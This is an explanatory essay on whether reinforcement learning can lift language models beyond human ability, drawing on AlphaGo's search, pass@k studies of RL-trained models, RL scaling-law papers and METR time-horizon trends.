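Developers run a very large number of attempts, and the bits from them add up. The best example is AlphaGo's policy network playing without search. After REINFORCE training on the results of about 1.28 million games, it won more than 80 percent of its games against the version it had started from. At one bit per game, those results take up about 160 kilobytes, so the network learned a great deal from very little information. Reinforcement learning for language models uses much the same method.

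This was possible because the network already played reasonable Go after training on human games. Choosing the best of 1,000 strategies that a model can already use takes only about 10 bits of information, and picking out a step with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 13. Teaching a model a large body of new facts takes far more, whatever the method. Pretraining therefore greatly reduces the information problem, but mainly for skills that consist of choosing well among things the model can already do.

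Noise slows learning from pass-or-fail results. Suppose a habit, such as checking a result before moving on, raises a model's success rate from 50 to 60 percent. About 200 attempts with the habit and 200 without it are enough for the difference to be twice the typical random error. If the habit only raises the rate to 51 percent, it takes about 20,000 of each. The number of attempts needed grows 100-fold each time the effect shrinks tenfold, so a model can learn habits with large effects much faster than subtle ones. That may help explain why the early gains from RL were so quick.

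There are also ways to get more information from each attempt. Partial marks can carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran Safe Superintelligence, favoured value functions. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that RL uses a lot of computing power because the attempts are very long and the model learns relatively little from each. He was reluctant even to call this scaling, and thought researchers should ask whether it was the most productive use of their computers. With a value function, a model that has pursued an idea for 1,000 steps and found it hopeless could learn that starting down that path was a mistake, without waiting for the final answer. Sutskever added that anything a value function makes possible should also be possible without one, only more slowly. If so, the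 information objection is about how much computing power RL needs and whether the labs can afford it.

#### Depth without breadth

Ord thinks RL is very good at taking a system through the human range to superhuman ability in a narrow field "without even a kink in the learning curve", as it did in Go. He expects imitation to slow down near the top of that range because there is nobody better left to copy. But he worries that RL's gains will be narrow. DeepMind had hoped that training on one Atari game would help its system learn others, and found that it usually made learning them harder. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers, because their training text covered thousands of subjects that nobody was targeting. Ord expects fewer surprises of this kind from RL, whose gains should stay closer to the tasks that developers chose for training.

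That prediction favours the weak version of the claim and goes against the strong one. It conflicts with the transfer that Douglas and Schulman expect, and by September 2026 Schulman and Millidge both thought RL was generalising better than information counts of this kind would suggest. Ord presents the loss of breadth as a hypothesis. Even a short lesson such as "check your work" can help with almost every task, and we can't tell from the arithmetic how widely a useful bit will apply.

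Karpathy's criticism that RL searches wastefully is compatible with his January 2025 view of large-scale RL as the only source of Move 37s, since a wasteful search can still eventually find such solutions. In the October interview he repeated that a model trained this way can discover solutions that a person might never come up with, and called that incredible.

### Search

Graepel's main argument is about how AlphaGo found move 37. The policy network, which supplied the program's intuition, would never have played the move by itself, and AlphaGo played it because of its search. He says people misremember the move as a flash of machine intuition. Using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, Graepel argues that AlphaGo combined fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) with slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A language model, in his view, has only System 1. Writing out a chain of reasoning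 extends the intuition but doesn't make it deliberate, because the model is still predicting one token after another. He argues that making the model bigger will improve its intuition but won't add System 2.

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, praised the article and said that real reasoning has to involve search, which language models can't do.

According to 机器之心, Graepel also names three faults that separate chatbots from what a scientist would call reasoning. They keep no explicit record of which hypotheses are open and how strong the evidence is. Their knowledge and their way of using it are mixed together in the same weights. The reasoning they show is often made up after they have reached the answer in some other way. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, replied that all three are true of people, and asked whether he himself counted as able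 to reason. Graepel answered that a person alone doesn't reason very well, reasons much better with pen and paper, and becomes really good only by following the scientific method. Duvenaud said that giving language models similar tools should then be enough to make them reason by Graepel's definition, and wondered whether Graepel was planning to do so.

Duvenaud's reply works well against the three faults, which concern trust more than ability. Nobody could tell what AlphaZero knew by inspecting its weights either, and Schut and colleagues needed elaborate methods to extract even a few of its concepts. Doctors have good reason to want reasoning they can audit, but a system can be superhuman without it.

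The point about search is harder to answer, because without search even AlphaGo Zero played only at about the level of a strong professional. But search also doesn't work without good intuition. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second using rules that people had written, an approach that would have been hopeless in Go.

But intuition and search were less separate in AlphaGo than Graepel suggests. The simulations that favoured move 37 relied partly on the value network, so learned judgement helped to overrule the prediction of what a human would play. AlphaZero learned to guess moves that it had at first needed a search to find, and in that sense deliberation can turn into intuition, as long as there is some deliberation to learn from.

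The real disagreement is over whether a language model's chain of reasoning counts as deliberation. A model can try an approach, notice that it fails, go back and try another, and RL rewards the attempts that succeed. This is a kind of search, but a much less reliable one than AlphaGo's. AlphaGo used the exact rules of the game to work out each position, stored every line it had considered, and compared the lines by fixed arithmetic. A language model uses the same network to propose an idea, predict its consequences and judge them, so a mistake in one step is likely to reappear in the others. But when the model can run a program or send a proof to a checker, an outside result can override its guess. Graepel says this same mechanism produced move 37.

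Adding AlphaGo's search directly to a language model is difficult. In Go, the search can return to a promising move hundreds of times, so the averages and visit counts in its selection formula become informative. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this doesn't work in language. There are tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and the same idea can be worded in many ways, so the search hardly ever visits the same continuation twice. The search would also need a reliable way to judge an unfinished argument, which nobody has for most subjects.

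Graepel has a commercial interest in the dispute. As Constantin reports in *Metis Reasoning* (2026), he left Google DeepMind in the summer and launched a company of that name in October. In its white paper, which opens with move 37, the company claims that no amount of scaling will solve some of the problems with language models. Metis plans a system that keeps an explicit record of what is known and how certain it is, accepts a new claim only if a separate judge finds enough evidence, and chooses each step by how much uncertainty it would remove. Graepel expects language models to propose the steps and help assess the evidence, so Duvenaud's guess was roughly right. The design also brings back the problem of rewards. In Go, the rules kept the search from being misled for long. If a language model helps decide whether the evidence supports a claim, a search that tries thousands of claims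 will tend to find the ones that the judge wrongly accepts.

Graepel's former employer seems to agree with him about the importance of search. Google DeepMind (2026) said in March that its latest Gemini models already used some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that AlphaGo's search and planning would be critical for general intelligence. Asked online why DeepMind hadn't backed his research, Graepel said the leading labs were all betting on scaling and that radical ideas are sometimes harder to pursue in a large organisation.

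His description of language models may also be going out of date. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of text. That would make it harder to say that such a model only predicts one token after another. It would not resolve Graepel's complaint about auditing, and would probably make auditing harder.

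One commenter found the whole argument absurd, given how much language models can already do. Graepel asked whether the models were reliable where nobody can check them, whether they had produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether the commenter would let one decide his medical treatment. The commenter conceded that the answer was not yet, but blamed current RL methods rather than the models' design. If Metis or anyone else builds a search around an ordinary language model and the system makes discoveries that more RL had failed to produce, Graepel will have correctly identified what was missing, and the forecast will have had the wrong cause.

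## Does the training produce solutions the starting model could not?

Graepel, Ord and Karpathy all doubt that reinforcement learning, as developers now apply it to language models, is an efficient way to find new ideas. Some experiments suggest that it finds none, and only makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already give occasionally. In that case, if the starting model can solve 70 percent of a set of problems with 1,000 attempts at each, even perfect training would only teach it to solve the same 70 percent on the first attempt. That would be extremely useful, but more RL would only make the model more reliable, and all three versions of the forecast would fail.

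A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking it could produce any solution. In practice, "could not" means that the model fails in as many attempts as researchers can run.

### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, most came from the Chinese Qwen family, and each got up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were clearly better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

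AIME 2024 consists of 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students. A base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of them at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

Yue and colleagues also ran the training themselves and tested the model on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Steps of RL | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
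| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall in pass@256 probably comes from a loss of diversity. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts. With eight attempts per problem, as in this training run, all eight fail 96 percent of the time, and in those cases the model learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, it learns to favour the approaches that work on easier problems, and the rare approach that solves this one can disappear. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's word choices as varied as the base model's, the trained model still fell behind at large $k$, so less varied word choice is only part of the explanation.

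The result is also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The table shows one RL algorithm, but the team tried six. Three of them scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on these problems, by at most 0.6 points, and all six did on an easier benchmark. These gaps amount to only a few problems, so they show little more than that the decline isn't inevitable. Douglas's reply that such experiments use far too little RL also applies to these runs, which lasted a few hundred steps.

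### ProRL and "The Invisible Leash"

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, argued that RL can take a model beyond what it could do at the start if training runs long enough and includes tasks that pretraining covered badly. They started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They kept the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, but periodically reset the reference point to the current model, so that the model could change a lot over several short stages. They reported that the trained model solved some problems, particularly logic puzzles, that the starting model missed even when sampled many times.

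Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, later tested the ProRL models much harder. Four of the eight authors had worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. They gave the second ProRL model and its starting model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Both models solved 2,388 of the questions, and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

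Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. One puzzle involves colouring the points of a network so that no two neighbours share a colour. On a hard version, the first ProRL model was right on its first attempt 96 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including another version of the colouring puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model led by 28 percent to 4 on the first attempt, but the starting model led by 40 percent to 30 after 1,024.

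The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The starting model could also solve about 98 percent of the questions that the second ProRL model could solve. The gains on a few puzzles seem real, but longer training did not prevent the losses. Wu and colleagues found a much smaller imbalance in the same direction in models with 7 and 14 billion weights.

They also compared RL with imitation, using the same base model and data set for both. Training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six mathematics benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model improved at every value of $k$ when it learned from a stronger model's solutions. Imitation can add to what a model can solve because worked solutions contain ideas the model may never have had, while a pass-or-fail reward only ranks its existing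 ideas.

### Lucky answers, length limits and small tests

Wu and colleagues report that with 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the starting model scored 93.3 percent and the first ProRL model 83.3 percent. Some of that lead could be luck, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Lucky guesses favour the model whose answers vary more, which is usually the one without RL.

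Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning to check whether its correct answers were lucky guesses. Of the 25 school-level problems it solved less than 5 percent of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, five of six did. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing, so luck can't explain the whole effect.

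Length limits distort the comparison in the other direction. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers scores zero, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models of up to 32 billion weights to their starting models. Under tight limits, 82 percent of the change in scores came from whether the model finished in time. When the models had enough tokens to finish, the trained ones were mainly more reliable. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

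Yang then examined 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved but its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. Only five turned out to be real gains. In most of the others, the starting model had failed by chance and solved the problem when Yang gave it more attempts. However, all 20 starting models had already learned long-form reasoning, so there was less left for RL to add.

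Small benchmarks are another problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do. Its evidence is that pass@64 for a model with 14 billion weights fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem on a test of 30.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model with 4 billion weights write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from RL. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent, so most of the accuracy gain was possible without losing as much variety.

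RL may teach a model a lot even if it changes only a few decisions, because those decisions can redirect everything after them, as a single move like AlphaGo's Move 37 can in a long game. The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the length of the answers.

### Studies that control what the model has already learned

Nobody knows exactly what text an ordinary model was pretrained on. A solution that looks new after RL may have been in that text, and a benchmark that resembles the text may not require any new solutions. Some researchers have therefore trained small models from scratch on text they generated themselves.

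Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic stories that took two to ten operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky answers. RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on stories within that range. On longer stories, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent if RL used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally. Training on much harder problems did not produce this gain.

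This may explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while ProRL's clearest gains were on unusual puzzles. The controlled study also found that RL depends on pretraining. When the researchers moved the stories to a new setting, RL could train the model to solve long problems there only if simple examples from that setting had made up at least about 1 percent of the pretraining data, and it failed when they made up 0.1 percent.

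In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe of University College London used an artificial language in which rules shorten strings of letters. Pretraining showed the model one rule at a time. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, but on the harder levels, working step by step took more tokens than that. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL on only the three easier levels, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

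The model had learned to combine steps. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it can turn "bae" into "a" in one step. The researchers could check every shortcut against the rules. They also tried a simpler method that imitates successful attempts and discards failures. It improved faster at first but then stalled, because it also copied invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in successful attempts. RL made those shortcuts less likely because they were more common in failed attempts.

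Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the circuits that were too long for the step-by-step route, even in 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 57 of 160 in 16 attempts, and every success used a valid shortcut.

These problems were hard mainly because of the length limit, so the starting model might have solved many of them one step at a time if the limit had been higher. Yang would probably attribute some of the gain to the model finishing within the limit. But the model also showed novelty on a very small scale, by finding valid shortcuts that nobody had shown it and reusing them on new problems.

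A task can also be too hard for a model for reasons other than length. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took puzzles from a 2010 game about sorting robots and wrote a new programming language for them, so no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary RL taught it nothing because there was no success to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched back to all-or-nothing scoring. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

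This is the clearest case of RL taking a language model from no success to mastery, and it depended on feedback given partway to a solution. The skill carried over to harder versions of trained tasks and to some combinations of them, but much less well to problems that needed a different approach. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier mathematics benchmark, similarly found accuracy near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy.

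### Why AlphaZero did not have this problem

AlphaZero started with random weights, so almost everything it learned was beyond what its starting network could do. A player choosing at random among 250 moves would find a particular sequence of ten about once in $10^{24}$ tries. Training had clearly added something, even without counting how many attempts the starting network would need.

AlphaGo is a closer comparison because it began by imitating people. Its imitation network gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a pass@k test with enough attempts would count the move as something the starting model could already do. But that network would practically never have played a whole game at AlphaGo's level by chance. Language models may be similarly limited on long problems. Most of these experiments use short problems, where a base model needs only a few lucky choices, but a long proof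 may need dozens, and then improving the odds at each step matters far more than making extra attempts.

Yue and colleagues point out that pretraining helps a language model by making sensible answers likely enough to earn a reward. It also restricts the model, because most answers that differ greatly from what it learned in pretraining are nonsense, so RL discourages such answers. AlphaZero started from random play, with no pretraining to restrict it, and its search kept finding better moves than its network's first choice.

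### Making the model try more

Several methods try to loosen these habits. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward of an attempt and $\beta$ sets how much the best attempts count. Near $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary average, and at very large values it approaches the best reward available. With ordinary training, a problem that the model solves once in 16 attempts has less than a quarter of the influence of one it solves half the time. At $\beta = 4$ it has about one and a half times as much. The method raised pass@k in mathematics above both the base models and ordinary RL, without lowering pass@1. But if all attempts fail, the update is still zero.

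In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combine RL with worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they find problems at the edge of the model's ability, train it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continue with RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. This is useful to a developer, but a system that needs a better teacher can't surpass the best one available.

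Starting RL earlier may also help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint. When the model first learned from worked examples, RL only made it more reliable at what it could already do.

Yue and colleagues hoped that agents would do better, because they can act, see the result and try something else. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gives this some support. On one category of tasks, the RL-trained model beat the starting model even at 64 attempts, but on another the training made no difference. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. Greater reliability could explain that result without any new ability. For example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a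 56 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 40 percent, it has a 64 percent chance in two attempts.

### What researchers have repeated on larger models

| Result | Largest model | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Base models catch up or overtake on standard benchmarks | 32 billion weights | Yes, by Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, the latter up to 14 billion |
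| Few newly solved problems once length limits are taken into account | 32 billion | One study, by Yang, covering 20 models |
| Lasting gains on a few logic puzzles | 1.5 billion | Partly, in a second test of the ProRL models |
| Mastery of invented tasks that the starting model almost never solves | 4 billion | Yes, on different tasks, by Sun and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues |

The evidence that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce comes from larger models than the evidence that RL can add new ones. None of this evidence comes from models as large as the leading commercial ones, and no leading lab appears to have published a comparison of its own model before and after RL with many attempts allowed per problem (large $k$).

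## How ability grows as reinforcement learning gets more compute

Douglas would answer many of these experiments by pointing out how little reinforcement learning they used. Whether that matters depends on how much ability models would gain from ten or a hundred times as much *compute*, the total calculation that goes into training. Researchers have measured how ability grows with compute in programs like AlphaZero, and since 2025 they have measured similar curves for language models.

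### What more compute did for AlphaZero

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how ability grows with compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and rated these versions by having them play some 700 million matches.

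A network played almost at random until it had received a minimum amount of compute, then improved steadily and finally levelled off. Over the steady range, the rating of the best network at each amount of compute rose by 500 Elo points with every tenfold increase in compute.

Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain. A rating $r$ corresponds to a playing strength $\gamma$ through

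$$r = 400\,\log_{10}\gamma$$

and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 500 points per tenfold increase therefore means that strength grows as $C^{1.25}$, where $C$ is compute. A player with twice its opponent's compute has odds of about 2.4 to 1, which Jones rounds to winning two-thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros found the same kind of curve in Connect Four and Pentago.

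Jones wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might mean that a network had learned a key insight. It never jumped, though Jones cautions that this could be specific to Hex. If chess behaves the same way, AlphaZero's four-hour rise past Stockfish was a smooth climb that looked sudden because DeepMind used so much compute so quickly.

Each AlphaZero network eventually stopped improving, and ability kept rising with compute only because larger networks surpassed smaller ones. For AlphaZero, getting the full benefit of more RL therefore also required a larger network.

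Jones also found that ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search during play, until no search remained.

### Ord's estimate for language models

In October 2025 Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, made a similar comparison for language models, using charts that OpenAI had published when it launched o1 and o3. Two of them show o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition, one against the compute OpenAI spent on RL and the other against the compute the model used to answer, known as *inference* compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell from the tick marks that each covered a factor of 100. A labelled copy in the November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, confirms this. Ord then reasoned as follows:

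1. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent.
2. With 100 times more RL, it rose only from about 33 to 66 percent, so the line is about half as steep. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take roughly 10,000 times more RL.
3. A chart from the o3 launch shows a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, which fits.
4. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. This also fits, because a factor of three is about half as far as a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale.
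5. Each GPT generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining than the last. Ord takes 100 times more training to be worth about 1,000 times more inference. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, a gain the size of one GPT generation takes about a million times more RL.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded up from about 4,300 on the o1 chart and about 7,400 on the o3 chart. The rounding hardly affects the argument, but the last step is much less well supported. Ord cites Jones and the research group Epoch AI for the trade-off between training and inference, yet Jones's figure of 15 for every factor of ten gives 225 over two factors of ten, not 1,000. Using 225 lowers Ord's answer from a million to about 50,000.

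Jones's training was also reinforcement learning, so a more direct comparison is possible. Ten times more RL was worth about 15 times more search in Hex, but only about three times more written reasoning in OpenAI's models. The comparison is rough because search and written reasoning are different, and because Jones could enlarge the network as training grew. Still, AlphaZero seems to have gained much more from additional RL than these language models did.

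Until 2025, RL's poor return on compute cost the labs little, because RL was such a small part of training. Ten times more RL might raise the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. But xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that RL now used as much compute as pretraining. At that point, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and each later one makes it nearly ten times as expensive. Ord expected one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended, or two in the November version.

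#### What readers objected to

Ord had linked the slow gains to the small amount of information in a pass-or-fail reward. One reader replied that this would explain the position of RL's line on the chart, but not its slope. If RL always learned 10,000 times less per unit of compute than pretraining, its line would be further to the right but just as steep. The line would be less steep only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

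Longer attempts could have that effect. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 updates. If attempts keep getting longer in proportion to the number of updates, ten times as many updates need about 100 times as much compute. A model that gains a fixed amount from every tenfold increase in updates then gains only half as much from every tenfold increase in compute. Ord agreed that this might account for a good part of the effect. If so, developers could partly fix the problem by limiting the length of attempts. The reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many.

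| Assumption | RL needed to match 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|
| Ord's exchange rate between training and inference | 1,000,000 times more |
| Jones's exchange rate, with the rest of Ord's argument | about 50,000 times more |
| The reader's guess | 1,000 to 10,000 times more |

Another reader thought Ord had missed the main reason for doing RL. A model eventually stops benefiting from extra thinking time, and RL raises the level at which this happens. GPT-5 with unlimited time is much better than GPT-4 with unlimited time. Ord partly allows for this, crediting RL with letting one Claude model make good use of about 30 times more reasoning. He worries that someone has to pay for that reasoning every time the model answers. This would make a leap expensive to use, but AlphaGo Zero also gained about 2,100 Elo points from search during play.

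### A curve with a ceiling

Ord's straight lines can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that levels off. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), including a single run of 100,000 hours on a model with 8 billion weights. DeepSeek used about as many hours for R1-Zero's RL, though on older chips. The curve is

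$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the average success rate after compute $C$, measured on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, and $R_0$ is the rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues found a $B$ of about 2 for their own method in one set of comparisons. With that value, a model has made 10 percent of its total gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90 percent at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99 percent at ten times. So 80 percent of the gain comes within a ninefold range of compute, and more of the same training beyond that range adds very little.

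When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run, it closely matched the remaining 50,000. But that test only doubled the compute, whereas Ord extrapolates over a factor of a million.

The best recipe's success rate had a ceiling of 0.61, give or take 0.02, so the 8-billion-weight model would still fail about 39 percent of its attempts however long it trained. Many popular refinements only got the model to its ceiling faster, but some changes raised the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts slowed progress at first but improved results later. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time also helped, which fits Silver and Sutton's point that a strong agent stops learning from a fixed supply of problems. A larger model surpassed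 the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

A ceiling would be a serious problem for a lab that planned to reach superhuman ability by running one recipe on one model for longer. But Jones's networks had ceilings too, and the next larger network had a higher one. A leap is still possible if labs can keep raising the ceiling, although it would then come partly from bigger models and better methods, not just RL compute. A success rate on a fixed set of problems also can't measure how far a model is above the human level.

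### The other scaling studies

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had fitted a different shape a month earlier. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. If $L$ is the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, they found

$$\log L = -k\,\log C + E$$

where $k$ measures how efficiently the model learns and $E$ sets its starting level. Under this law there is no ceiling below 100 percent, and every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. The fraction can be small, though. If $k$ were 0.1, a tenfold increase would remove about a fifth of the errors, and halving them would take about 1,000 times more compute.

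Larger models had a higher $k$, but the advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion weights. The same law fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. Training could repeat each problem up to 25 times without clear harm, so a shortage of problems need not stop training immediately. Almost none of the gain carried over to subjects outside mathematics.

Each team's formula fits that team's data well. The formulas differ mainly in their predictions for much more compute than either team used, so they don't show whether a large RL run will hit a ceiling.

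Two studies from October 2026 also leave the question open. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) examined RL in general, using small agents that play the video games Starpilot and Craftax rather than language models. The agents' Elo-style rating rose by roughly 220 to 240 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The trend held well enough to predict ratings for runs 100 times larger, though the predictions were about 80 points too high. The ordinary game score was much harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law applies to every environment.

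The other paper, *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), did use language models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, but fitted no scaling law. The researchers merged the weights of two versions saved during one training run. On AIME 2024, the merged model scored 54.2 percent, against 50.8 percent for the best version from the run. The test has 30 problems, and each model answered each problem four times, so the merged model gave four more correct answers out of 120.

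### Has progress slowed down?

Like Ord, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected the gains that take little compute to run out. It observed that progress had sped up to about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute.

The measure in the post's title comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

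In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again a factor of ten a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If the seven-month trend had continued since then, they would have reached about seven hours. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, but within weeks that looked too low, and she explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

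So the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, although the forum post's prediction also covers 2027. Ord's scaling estimates could still be right, because they describe what RL adds for a fixed thinking time, and METR's trend doesn't hold thinking time fixed. But Ord's conclusion that the labs might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence looks too pessimistic given the results since then, unless nearly all the progress came from somewhere else.

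The pace of growth seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR said in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

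Time horizons are also much shorter on labs' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks their models complete 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long.

### How much of the rise is due to reinforcement learning

The newer models on METR's chart may also be larger, have better pretraining data or run for longer on each task. Millidge estimates that training on synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80 percent of the way to its final level, which would leave a fairly small share for RL itself.

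Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. This is the pattern one would expect if RL had caused the speedup, but better synthetic data could also produce it, because labs have aimed much of their other work at the same subjects.

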